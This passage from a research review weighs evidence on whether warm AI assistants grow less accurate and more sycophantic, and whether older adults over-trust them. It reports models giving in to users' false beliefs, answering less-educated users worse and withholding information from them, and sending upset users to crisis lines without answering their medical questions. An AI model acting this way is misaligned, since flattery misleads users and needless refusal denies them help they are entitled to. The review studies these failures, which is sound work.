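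This objection is serious because it suggests that warmth might have had little to do with the losses on plain questions. But there are several reasons to think it does not explain everything.

Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which seem easier to damage, and on nearly ten times as many conversations. Heavier training could do harm that lighter training does not. Their result also doesn't explain the cold models. If ShareGPT conversations were harmful in any style, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o should have lost accuracy after cold training, but their accuracy barely changed. The curt rewriting may have improved the examples, which might also be why Llama-70b became more accurate.

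The experiment by Shi and colleagues also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest effects. It measured sycophancy with questions of opinion in philosophy, language research and politics. The models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any extra training, so there was almost no room for warmth to increase that rate.

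Their tests of instructions are another reason for doubt, since instructions involve no training replies. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the warm instruction from the earlier paper, its score fell from 55% to 43% on medical exam questions and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini lost only about 2 points on the exam questions. Instructions like this evidently change more than tone, since the same one even raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. A long, detailed instruction may help a weak model to organise its work.

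The warm examples may also be flawed. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making the replies friendlier, the models may have learned to agree with users from examples of agreement rather than from warmth itself.

Some of the accuracy loss on plain questions probably came from the training replies, particularly in the smaller models. The case that warmth makes models more likely to endorse false beliefs is stronger, but it rests mainly on one team's work. Repeating the original experiment with unaltered replies on GPT-4o or Llama-70b would help a lot to settle the matter.

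### Attempts to keep warm models accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest keeping warm models accurate by rewarding them for warmth and accuracy at the same time, or by training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They did not test either method.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone of the training examples to the task. They assembled 4,803 examples from ten sources, including mathematics, medicine and counselling, and made two versions of the set. Every reply in the first version was warm. In the second, replies were direct for mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for emotional support. A question about warfarin and ibuprofen would therefore get a professional answer in the second version, even if the user was upset.

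Both versions did much less damage than ShareGPT had. With uniformly warm replies, Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA did not fall. This is encouraging, but many of the training examples came from the same collections as the test questions, so the models had in effect been trained for the test.

Uniformly warm training still made the models less honest. One test puts a model under pressure, for instance by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether it then contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. All three models' honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. The versions whose tone varied by subject all scored higher than the uniformly warm ones, and one beat its original score by 20 points. However, varying the tone did not eliminate sycophancy. Llama resisted the user's opinion only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

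A different method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good replies instead of giving it examples to imitate. When Shi and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model mainly for empathy, its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. Its medical exam score rose slightly. This was a single run on one model, but it is notable because it involved no ShareGPT replies.

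*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between warmth and sycophancy inside a model. The researchers used activation steering, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait and strengthens or weakens it while the model is running. Strengthening warmth did not increase sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. This is weak evidence that warmth doesn't cause sycophancy, because the model was already sycophantic 85% of the time and its warmth score rose by only 4.5 points.

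The opposite change, weakening the sycophancy pattern, had a clearer effect. It cut sycophancy from 85% to 46%, but it also cut the warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues then adjusted the two patterns mathematically so that changing one would interfere less with the other. This brought warmth back up to 43%, with sycophancy at about 52%. In this model, at least, the two traits overlap but are partly separable.

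### Do the results apply to current models?

The five original models are now two years old, and companies have more elaborate ways of training an assistant's character than fine-tuning it on a few thousand replies. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect many makers of companion chatbots to keep using simple methods like theirs. That seems plausible for small firms that build on open models, but it applies less to the assistants that most people use.

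In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on current models. They tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did not train any of them to be warm. Another AI model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A separate model then judged whether the assistant gave in without good reason and whether it properly acknowledged the user's feelings. A reply that comforted the user and held to the facts would pass on both counts.

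Sycophancy remains common under this kind of pressure, with the models failing in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult scenarios, so these are not rates for everyday use. Seven of the eight models were rarely cold. The exception, Grok 4.6, gave in least often and neglected the user's feelings most often. Nearly all of the failures (94%) came after the assistant's first reply, which suggests that single-message tests, like those of Ibrahim and colleagues, could miss much of the problem.

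Pulipaka and colleagues then instructed the models to put accuracy first. Failures from sycophancy fell from 64% to 7% for Gemini and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra. But all eight models became colder, and Gemini's failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third instruction, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy failures from the original 64% to 25% for Gemini and from 27% to 8% for GPT-6 Astra, without making either model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned this instruction to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result shows that current models can be much less sycophantic without losing their warmth.

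Anthropic has described a similar tension in its own models. In late 2025, it gave its Claude 4.5 models real conversations that older models had begun, some of them sycophantic, and measured how often the new models changed course appropriately. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, because it had trained Haiku to push back more, which some users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. This explanation is the company's interpretation, not the result of a controlled experiment. In simulated conversations that the new models handled from the start, all three were far less sycophantic than their predecessor. Later training also helped. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships.

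Recent models therefore still show a tension between warmth and honesty, but its size seems to depend heavily on how developers train and instruct them. Applying the 7.43-point figure to an assistant released this year would be a mistake.

### Users who seem vulnerable

A model might also answer some people less accurately because of who they appear to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model tested did somewhat worse for users who seemed to have less education or weaker English, and worst for those who seemed to have both. Claude also withheld information more often from users who seemed less educated. One explanation the paper offers is that companies train models on human ratings, and raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The models tested were much older than today's,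 so the problem may have changed since.

Distress has more mixed effects. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions and gave them to two base models and four versions trained on their own examples. Honesty improved in all six models and sycophancy fell slightly, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The base Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred an upset user to crisis services instead of answering the medical question. Almost all of this drop occurred when the emotional sentence came after the question; accuracy fell by only about 1 point when it came before. The medical reasoning test had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

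When a frightened person asks about a drug and the assistant sends her to a helpline, she may be left without an answer she needs. This is a different kind of failure from telling her something false, and agreeing with her less often would not fix it.

These experiments varied emotion, education, language and nationality, but not age. They provide no evidence that a model answers an 81-year-old less accurately than a 40-year-old who writes the same message. Older people could still get less accurate answers if they more often write in ways that lead to errors, such as by mentioning sadness alongside a medical question.

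These tests all measure the error rate, which is only one part of the earlier formula for accepted errors. A user may laugh at the reply about Argentina when she asks about Hitler's death, but be unable to tell that an answer about her tablets is wrong. Researchers have to show people the answers to learn whether a warm tone makes them more likely to believe the wrong ones.

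## Experiments with older adults: agreeable and disagreeable assistants compared

Older people's trust in an assistant seems to depend on how it speaks to them. *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026; later revised and retitled *Tell Me Why, When, and How*) reports an experiment in which 140 Americans with an average age of 66 rated Robin, a fictional AI assistant for the home. Those who heard an agreeable Robin trusted it more than those who heard a disagreeable one. Robin never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would more readily accept errors from an agreeable assistant. It is also hard to tell whether kindness raised trust or rudeness lowered it.

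### How the experiment worked

Participants watched storyboards rather than using Robin themselves. The storyboards were short illustrated scenes about an older man named Arthur who has Robin, a box-like device, in his home. In one scene, the participant clicks a button to hear Robin tell Arthur that it is time to drink water, and then clicks another to hear Robin explain that the room has become warmer.

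Each participant heard only one of four versions of Robin: agreeable, disagreeable, outgoing or reserved. GPT-5 wrote the lines from detailed instructions about tone and wording, and the researchers checked and edited them. The same synthetic voice read all the lines in an emotionally neutral setting, so any warmth came from the words. When it is time to take out the trash, the agreeable Robin says that Arthur likes to do this on Thursdays after breakfast and adds, "I thought now might be a helpful time to nudge you." The disagreeable Robin says that he has skipped trash day before and warns that "not doing it today would just repeat that mess."

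Robin explained its reminders and alerts by referring either to earlier conversations or to sensors in the house, such as one showing that the bin was full. Each participant saw 16 scenes, half of them routine reminders and half emergencies such as fire hazards. Both kinds of explanation appeared in both settings, and participants rated Robin after every four scenes. The ratings covered trust, reliance, empathy, likeability, intelligence, satisfaction with Robin's explanations, and whether participants would want to use such an assistant.

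### Higher ratings, except for intelligence

The agreeable Robin scored higher than the disagreeable one on every measure except intelligence. The table gives the median rating of each Robin, with 35 participants in each group.

| Rating | Disagreeable | Reserved | Outgoing | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Reliance (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
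| Likeability (out of 5) | 3.40 | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.75 | 4.04 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 4.35 | 4.65 | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| Intention to use (out of 7) | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Empathy (out of 100) | 38 | 32 | 52 | 59 |

The researchers measured the differences with a rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which ranges from 0, when neither group tends to give higher ratings, to 1, when everyone in one group gives higher ratings than everyone in the other. On the six measures where the agreeable Robin was rated higher than the disagreeable one, *r* was between about .30 and .38. For trust it was .33, which means that a random person from the agreeable group would give a higher trust rating than a random person from the disagreeable group about two times in three.

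The result for trust is weaker than those for empathy and likeability. In the first version of the paper, Mathur and colleagues compared all four Robins at once and found reliable differences only in empathy and likeability. The revised version compares the agreeable and disagreeable Robins directly, which makes a difference between them easier to detect. This comparison is reasonable because the researchers designed the two as a pair, but it would be more convincing if they had relied on it from the start.

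The lack of a difference in intelligence ratings fits the stereotype content model. However, participants gave Robin the highest possible score on 52% of the questions about its intelligence, so there was little room for a kinder manner to raise the ratings. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than about half a standard deviation, but not a smaller one. They also found that agreeableness clearly affected empathy ratings more than intelligence ratings.

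### Did people still notice the evidence?

Warmth could do harm by distracting people from the quality of an assistant's reasons, but participants generally preferred the better reasons. A sensor reading is usually better evidence of a fire than something Arthur said earlier, and participants rated Robin higher on trust, reliance, satisfaction, intelligence and intention to use when it cited sensors. Almost all of this advantage came from the emergencies.

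In emergencies, trust in the reserved Robin rose by about half a point out of 5 when it cited sensors, and trust in the disagreeable Robin rose by about 0.4. Trust in the agreeable and outgoing Robins stayed fairly stable. At first sight, warmth seems to have made people less responsive to evidence, perhaps because they judged the friendlier Robins by their manner instead.

But a larger change in one group than in another can arise by chance. Mathur and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of sensor evidence depended on Robin's agreeableness and found no sign that it did. The effect did depend on whether Robin was outgoing or reserved. The researchers suggest that a concise, matter-of-fact style lets people concentrate on the information. With routine scenes and emergencies combined, the first version's analysis also found that participants trusted the agreeable Robin more, and said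 they would rely on it more, when it cited sensors, so they were evidently still listening to its reasons.

Trust was highest in the experiment when the reserved Robin cited sensors in routine reminders. This suggests that warmth may not be the main source of older people's trust.

### The 70-person paper

*Who wants to be nagged by AI?* almost certainly describes participants from the larger study, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Both compare 35 people who heard an agreeable Robin with 35 who heard a disagreeable one. The median ratings are identical, and so are the correlations between participants' own personalities and their ratings. The 70-person paper reports a smaller effect on trust (.29, compared with .33) only because the researchers used a different formula. Converting its test statistics gives the larger study's figures.

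In the 70-person paper, Mathur and colleagues also concluded that the benefits of warmth diminish in emergencies, where clarity may matter more. Their evidence was that the agreeable Robin had a statistically significant lead on six measures in routine scenes but only three in emergencies. This count does not show that the lead shrank, since a slightly smaller lead can fall just short of significance.

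The researchers used data from all 140 participants to test directly whether the effect of personality differed between routine scenes and emergencies. Only the intention to use Robin showed any sign of a difference, and this sign disappeared once they corrected for having tested seven measures. The experiment therefore does not support the plausible idea that people care less about tone in an emergency.

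### Rewarding kindness or punishing rudeness

The experiment had no neutral version of Robin, and the disagreeable one was rude. Participants described it as "condescending" and objected to its "little digs". One thought its explanations were adequate but disliked being judged. If participants trusted this version less than the agreeable one, the rudeness could explain the difference, so the result would not show that agreeableness had misled them.

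The two Robins' lines also differed in content. In the trash example, the disagreeable Robin mentioned Arthur's past failure, while the agreeable one mentioned his preference. In the version with sensors, the disagreeable Robin pointed out that he had been in the kitchen several times without opening the bin. Participants may have disliked the reproach more than the lack of warmth.

The reserved Robin was the closest to neutral. It told Arthur that it was reminding him because he preferred to take the trash out on Thursday mornings, and added neither encouragement nor criticism. Participants liked it almost as much as the agreeable Robin (4.10, compared with 4.25) and were just as willing to use it. They liked the disagreeable Robin much less (3.40). They also trusted the disagreeable Robin less, by 0.40 points compared with the agreeable one and 0.25 points compared with the reserved one.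 These results suggest that rudeness had a greater effect than kindness.

More agreeable participants liked the disagreeable Robin less (a correlation of −.50) and trusted it less (−.36), but participants' agreeableness made no detectable difference to their opinion of the agreeable Robin. If participants had been responding to warmth, the most agreeable among them might have been expected to like the agreeable Robin more than others did. This also suggests that the disagreeable Robin put participants off, rather than that the agreeable one's warmth attracted them.

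However, warmth may well have increased trust a little by itself. On reliance, the reserved Robin (3.60), which participants thought the least empathetic of all, was closer to the disagreeable one (3.45) than to the agreeable one (3.85). When Mathur and colleagues asked how agreeable the two versions were, the disagreeable Robin scored 3.23 out of 5, slightly above the middle of the scale, and the agreeable one 4.17. The average participant therefore did not find the disagreeable Robin especially nasty, despite the comments of the most annoyed participants. An experiment would need a polite, neutral Robin to measure the effect of warmth alone.

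### Trust in an assistant that is never wrong

The experiment provides little evidence about over-trust, because Robin was always right. If it warned Arthur about a fire hazard, there was one. Any additional trust in the agreeable Robin was therefore warranted in these scenes. If anything, the disagreeable manner produced too little trust, since anyone who doubted that Robin was doubting accurate warnings.

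The same extra trust would be harmful if Robin were wrong. Suppose a sensor's battery has failed, and Robin kindly assures Arthur that the stove is off when it is on. Someone who trusts Robin because it is kind might not get up to look. The experiment did not test this. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that they varied the source of Robin's evidence but not whether it was correct. They warn that this matters most in emergencies, where citing sensors raised ratings most and a false reading could do the most damage.

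The experiment also measured reliance only by asking participants five questions about how far they would rely on Robin, because they had nothing to act on. Participants were judging an assistant that spoke to somebody else. They might find Robin's remarks to Arthur charming but grow tired of such remarks at home, or think them harmless until they concerned their own forgetfulness.

The sample was not especially vulnerable. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and needed a record of at least a year with 98% of their work approved. They also had to pass attention checks, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants. A person with moderate dementia would be unlikely to qualify. The results apply to people in their sixties who are comfortable online and probably better than average at noticing when a computer is wrong.

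### Formal and informal speech

Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, avoided the problem of rudeness by making both versions of their assistant polite. In a simulated home, 34 middle-aged adults (50 to 64) and 24 older adults (65 to 80) each spent about an hour alone with a smart speaker. It guided them through games on a tablet and asked what they thought of the games. Participants believed they were talking to an AI, but a researcher in another room chose its replies from a script.

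Half of the participants heard a formal assistant and half heard an informal one. Both used the same voice and gave much the same information. The formal version referred to itself by name and said it was "pleased to make your acquaintance", while the informal version spoke in the first person and said it was excited to meet them. In a check with 145 other people, the formal lines scored 5.27 for formality on a seven-point scale and the informal ones 3.99, so the informal assistant was only mildly informal.

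The assistant's style had no detectable effect on how much participants liked or trusted it, or on how intelligent they thought it was. But the older adults were much more willing to keep using the informal version, especially if they were less agreeable themselves. Middle-aged participants were about equally willing to use either version.

Chin and colleagues also asked participants to complete the sentence "RAVA is like a ...", where RAVA is the assistant's name. Older adults tended to compare the formal version to professionals such as librarians and teachers. They more often compared the informal version to friends and relatives, including the aunt in the paper's title. Middle-aged participants made about the same comparisons for both versions.

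This suggests that friendliness could lead to dependence without first increasing trust. Across both age groups, participants who liked the assistant more were more willing to continue using it (a correlation of .44), but those who trusted it more were not detectably more willing (.13). An older woman might keep talking to an assistant that reminds her of her aunt without deciding that it is reliable. She might eventually ask it about more important things, but a two-hour experiment cannot show whether she would.

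The study had only about 12 older adults for each style, and half of the older group had a master's degree or doctorate. With so few people, Chin and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect on trust. The finding that style mattered most to less agreeable older adults depends on even smaller groups, and another experiment would need to confirm it.

### Companions that do not pretend to be human

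Research in Singapore suggests that older people may prefer a chatbot that is warm without seeming human. Psychologists at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built Ami Chat, a companion chatbot that older people speak to aloud. It appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman and replies in short, colloquial phrases. In *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to it for about 20 minutes and then filled in questionnaires. Those who felt closer to it in conversation were keener to use it in daily life. Once the researchers accounted for this closeness, those who found it more human-like were less keen.

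The same laboratory found this pattern again with 140 people aged 60 to 89, according to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*. Standard factors, such as confidence in using the technology, explained 26% of the variation in people's intention to use the chatbot. Feelings about the conversation, such as whether the chatbot seemed genuine, close and human-like, explained a further 27%. Yow Wei Quin, the psychologist who led the research, suggested that people may like a chatbot that converses well but dislike one that poses as a person.

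Asian Scientist's headline, *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), is too strong. Everyone used the same chatbot, so nobody chose between a human-like companion and an obviously artificial one. The negative result for human-likeness also holds only when comparing people who felt equally close to the chatbot. Closeness and human-likeness probably overlap a lot, and such similar impressions are hard to separate with a questionnaire, particularly in a group of 32. It is unclear whether making Ami Chat less human-like would lead more people to use it.

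Sou and colleagues found that people who thought the chatbot more empathetic viewed it more favourably and felt closer to it. If older people value empathy but don't value a chatbot pretending to be human, developers could remind them that they are talking to a machine without making the chatbot less appealing.

More worryingly, the larger study found that people who rated their health less positively were more interested in using the chatbot. Asia Research News reports that this was mainly because of difficulty concentrating and lower life satisfaction. People who find it hard to concentrate may also find it hard to check what a chatbot tells them. Even if a warm manner affects everyone equally, the people least able to catch a chatbot's mistakes could end up using it the most. This is speculation, because the study measured intentions after one session. The researchers plan to follow people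 who use a renamed version, Ami-Go, over a longer period.

### The case for making assistants warm

Mathur and colleagues recommend making a home assistant highly agreeable by default if the aim is for older people to find it caring and likeable. They consider these qualities important for continued use. An assistant can't remind someone to take her tablets if she has stopped using it. They also argue that a single agreeable default would suit most people, because participants' own personalities made no detectable difference to how they rated the agreeable Robin.

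Other research with older adults supports some of this. Chin and colleagues describe a field study in which 15 older people preferred a polite voice assistant, and an experiment in which an assistant's perceived sociability was critically important to both younger and older adults. Mathur and colleagues cite design workshops in which older people asked for polite and empathetic language.

Another argument for warmth is unrelated to how long people use an assistant. People want others to respect them and to let them make their own decisions, and the disagreeable Robin's remarks went against both wishes. An 80-year-old should not have to put up with insults from a device in her kitchen, even if they would make her more careful. A designer who made assistants unpleasant to prevent over-trust would be treating older people badly for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated.

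This is a strong argument for courtesy, but a weaker one for emotional warmth. Psychologists divide agreeableness into politeness (respect for social norms) and compassion (concern for others). The reserved Robin showed little concern for Arthur but was never insulting, and participants liked it nearly as much as the agreeable Robin. Some found it "abrupt", and one wanted a more joyful tone for older people, though others might find too much cheerfulness patronising. The researchers slowed Robin's speech by 10% to make it easier to follow. They didn't slow it more because older people can find very slow speech condescending.

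In their first version, Mathur and colleagues suggest pairing a reserved manner with detailed sensor evidence when the stakes are high, and using a livelier manner for casual conversation. The woman who asked about ibuprofen would then get a brief answer that named the interaction with warfarin and gave its source. They present the combination as a way to maximise trust, but maximum trust is desirable only in an assistant that is nearly always right. If a sensor were faulty, a calm assistant that quoted its reading could be more misleading than a chatty one.

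### Do older people accept more errors?

None of these studies measured how often people accept an assistant's mistakes, and none specifically recruited people with cognitive impairments, who are central to the worry about over-trust. To find out whether age or impairment makes people accept more errors, researchers would need to give different groups the same mix of right and wrong answers and record which answers each group accepted.

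Researchers need to count the correct answers people accept as well as the wrong ones, because someone who accepts everything will also accept every correct answer. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Older adults, first possibility | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
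| Older adults, second possibility | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Older adults might accept more wrong answers than younger adults for either of two reasons. If they also accept more right answers, they are more inclined to believe the assistant whether it is right or wrong, which would resemble the truth bias that older adults showed in the lie detection experiment. A general warning to be careful might then help. If they accept only as many right answers as younger adults do, they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general warning could then make them reject good answers along with bad ones, so they would need help with checking answers, such as a pharmacist's number beside any advice about medicines.

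Adding warmth to the experiment would require a warm and a plain version of the assistant for each age group. Suppose warmth raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 40% to 50% among younger adults and from 50% to 60% among older ones. Older people using the warm version would accept the most wrong answers, but warmth would have harmed them no more than it harmed younger people. The increase would have to be larger among older people to show that they are more susceptible to warmth. Detecting a difference between two increases takes many more participants than detecting either increase alone, and groups of 35 would probably be too small.

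Researchers would also have to choose the questions carefully. A retired nurse may catch an error about warfarin that a 25-year-old would miss, while the younger person may be quicker to notice a wrong answer about phone settings. If researchers tested only one topic, they could easily mistake a difference in knowledge for an effect of age. Experiments on people with memory problems also raise an ethical difficulty. Researchers normally correct false information at the end of a session, but a participant with dementia might remember the false answer and forget the correction. It would be safer to use harmless questions, or to ask people what a character like Arthur should do, although their answers might reveal less about what they would do themselves.

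## Experiments with adults in general: friendly tone and agreement tested apart

Researchers have run more revealing experiments with adults of all ages, recording decisions and wrong answers as well as opinions of the assistant. A friendly tone had small, contradictory effects. It made an assistant less persuasive in one experiment, may have led people to agree with a chatbot more in another, and was associated with fewer mistakes in a third. Agreeing with the user had a more consistent effect. It left people surer of what they already thought.

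### Praise and emojis in an argument about flooding

To test tone by itself, researchers have to give everyone the same information and change only how the assistant expresses it. Yazan and colleagues came close in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 British adults, with an average age of 41, to imagine a city that was planning an automatic flood barrier. In the scenario, experts had assessed the project and recommended setting money aside for its risks, leaving less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

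They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant came in four versions, all using the same arguments. The two warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. One warm and one neutral version explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

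| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 58% |
| Neutral, with personal references | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, with personal references | 8.2 | 56% |

Without the personal references, warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have made people guarded, or that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not measure either effect.

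The experiment doesn't show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive. Among the versions with personal references, the warm one was slightly more persuasive, and averaged over all four versions, warmth reduced persuasion by only about 2 points. Both differences could be chance. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 9 or 10 points, but not one of 7, so a repeat could easily give a different result. The warm answers were easier to read, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this.

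Tone made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. A plain assistant could therefore turn people against expert advice. But each version had only about 70 people who had first approved the budget, so the researchers could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

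Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty less but were more likely to follow the assistant.

The warmth in this experiment was rather superficial. The assistant praised questions and used emojis, but it expressed no sympathy and showed no interest in the participant's feelings. Participants rated even the neutral versions 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.4 for the warm ones. The city was fictional, so participants had nothing personal at stake. The budget also had no correct answer, so people who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake, and the experiment could measure persuasion and reliance but not overreliance.

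### Warm answers to factual questions

The same researchers' other experiment, *The Decision to Verify*, did use questions with right and wrong answers, and its 199 participants could check what a warm or neutral chatbot told them. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India. When the chatbot was wrong, it named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads malaria but is not a man-eater. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional words and "Amazing question!" at the start.

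Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. A participant who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about two-thirds of the time. This is the most direct evidence that a friendly tone leads people to accept errors, although it is weaker than it looks.

Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, by a factor of about 1.9. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant (p = .030, compared with .057 for right answers). But the effect of warmth was not significant when all answers were combined (p = .077). If warmth did anything, it probably made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Participants with the warm chatbot did not score significantly worse, even on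 the questions it got wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people looked answers up. Yazan and colleagues propose that warmth matters when people are uncertain. Someone who finds that a website contradicts the chatbot has to decide which to believe, and may give a friendly chatbot the benefit of the doubt. This is plausible, but they did not vary how uncertain people were or test whether warmth had more effect on the uncertain ones. They call this explanation an earlier finding in their flood paper, but it is still only a hypothesis.

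They also describe the influence of warmth as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven disliked it. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But people can notice a cheerful tone without thinking it worth mentioning, so it is only weak evidence of a subconscious effect that the other 192 didn't mention it.

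Another problem with the analysis is that the researchers adjusted for participants' general trust in chatbots but asked about it only after the experiment. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would have hidden part of its effect.

### A polite chatbot in a hard quiz

In the quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues, by contrast, students accepted fewer false answers from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one. The students were 18 to 23 years old and attended a university or a military academy. Of the 196 who took part, 120 had help from one of the two chatbots, which gave false answers to 9 of the 30 questions. On a question about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, the chatbot might credit an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni instead of the actual architect, Julia Morgan.

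Students with the polite chatbot accepted nearly as many of its correct answers as those with the neutral one, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They were slightly better at telling its true answers from its false ones. They also found the quiz more mentally demanding, which led Pak and colleagues to suggest that the polite wording made students pay closer attention. Alternatively, they write, students may have examined the answers more carefully because they did not expect politeness from a machine. That novelty would presumably fade with daily use.

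The published percentages probably understate how much the students relied on the chatbot. According to the paper, the neutral group accepted 64% of the correct answers and 25% of the false ones, and got 68% of the quiz right. These figures cannot all be correct. To score 68%, the group would have needed to get 77% of the nine misleading questions right, but accepting 25% of the false answers leaves at most 75%. The figures are consistent if they are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students accepted about 83% of the false answers from the neutral chatbot and 67% of those from the polite one. Politeness would then have helped more than the paper suggests, but students would still have accepted most of the false answers from either chatbot.

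The polite answers may also have differed from the neutral ones in more than politeness. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the neutral answers to include polite phrases. The polite version of the false answer about Hearst Castle ended with the remark that Fabbroni's role "warrants polite further inquiry", and the neutral version had no similar remark. A student could reasonably take this as a hint that the story was uncertain. If other polite answers contained similar hints, the students may have been responding to those rather than to the politeness.

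Another limitation is that students found out after each quiz question whether they had answered correctly, so they could quickly learn that the chatbot made mistakes. A person who asks an assistant about her medicines usually gets no such feedback, or gets it too late.

Earlier research on polite machines is just as mixed. Pak and colleagues describe a flight simulator study from 2004 in which people performed about as well with a polite but unreliable system as with a rude but reliable one, and trusted the two about equally. In a 2023 study of more advanced automation, people performed better when the system was less polite. The researchers thought rudeness might have made people less confident in themselves and therefore more willing to follow the machine.

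### Trust without a friendly voice

An assistant can also gain people's trust by sounding professional. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to check a chatbot for problematic or unfair responses. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that they considered it more trustworthy after questioning it, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

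Many participants treated their trick questions as a test that the chatbot had passed. Passing a difficult test is a good reason to trust something more, but these tests were often easy. A participant might check that the chatbot refused to explain how to make a bomb and miss a subtle social bias. Trust also rose among people who did find a problem, which is harder to justify, although some of them may have expected the chatbot to be much worse.

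The university calls the tendency to mistake polished delivery for reliable information the "charisma trap". It attributes the trust partly to the chatbot's professional tone, quick replies and citations. The researchers studied what happens when people probe a chatbot. They did not compare a charming chatbot with a dull one, so the results do not show that charisma caused the trust. The results do suggest that people would still have other reasons to trust an assistant too much if it were less warm.

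Different kinds of friendliness may also have different effects. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) found that people can consider a search chatbot's information more credible when the chatbot seems agreeable or conscientious, and less credible when it seems extraverted. Emojis and "Amazing question!" may sound more extraverted than kind. If so, the experiments by Yazan and colleagues may provide little evidence about a calm assistant that seems to care.

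### Compliments and agreement combined

In their experiment on driverless cars, Sun and Wang varied tone and agreement separately. The 224 American participants, who averaged about 35 years old, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for roughly six minutes. The chatbot first gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. An "adaptive" chatbot then gave only arguments that supported this opinion, while a "consistent" one kept presenting both sides. Both chatbots had a complimentary and a neutral version.

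Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| Tone | Adapts to the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

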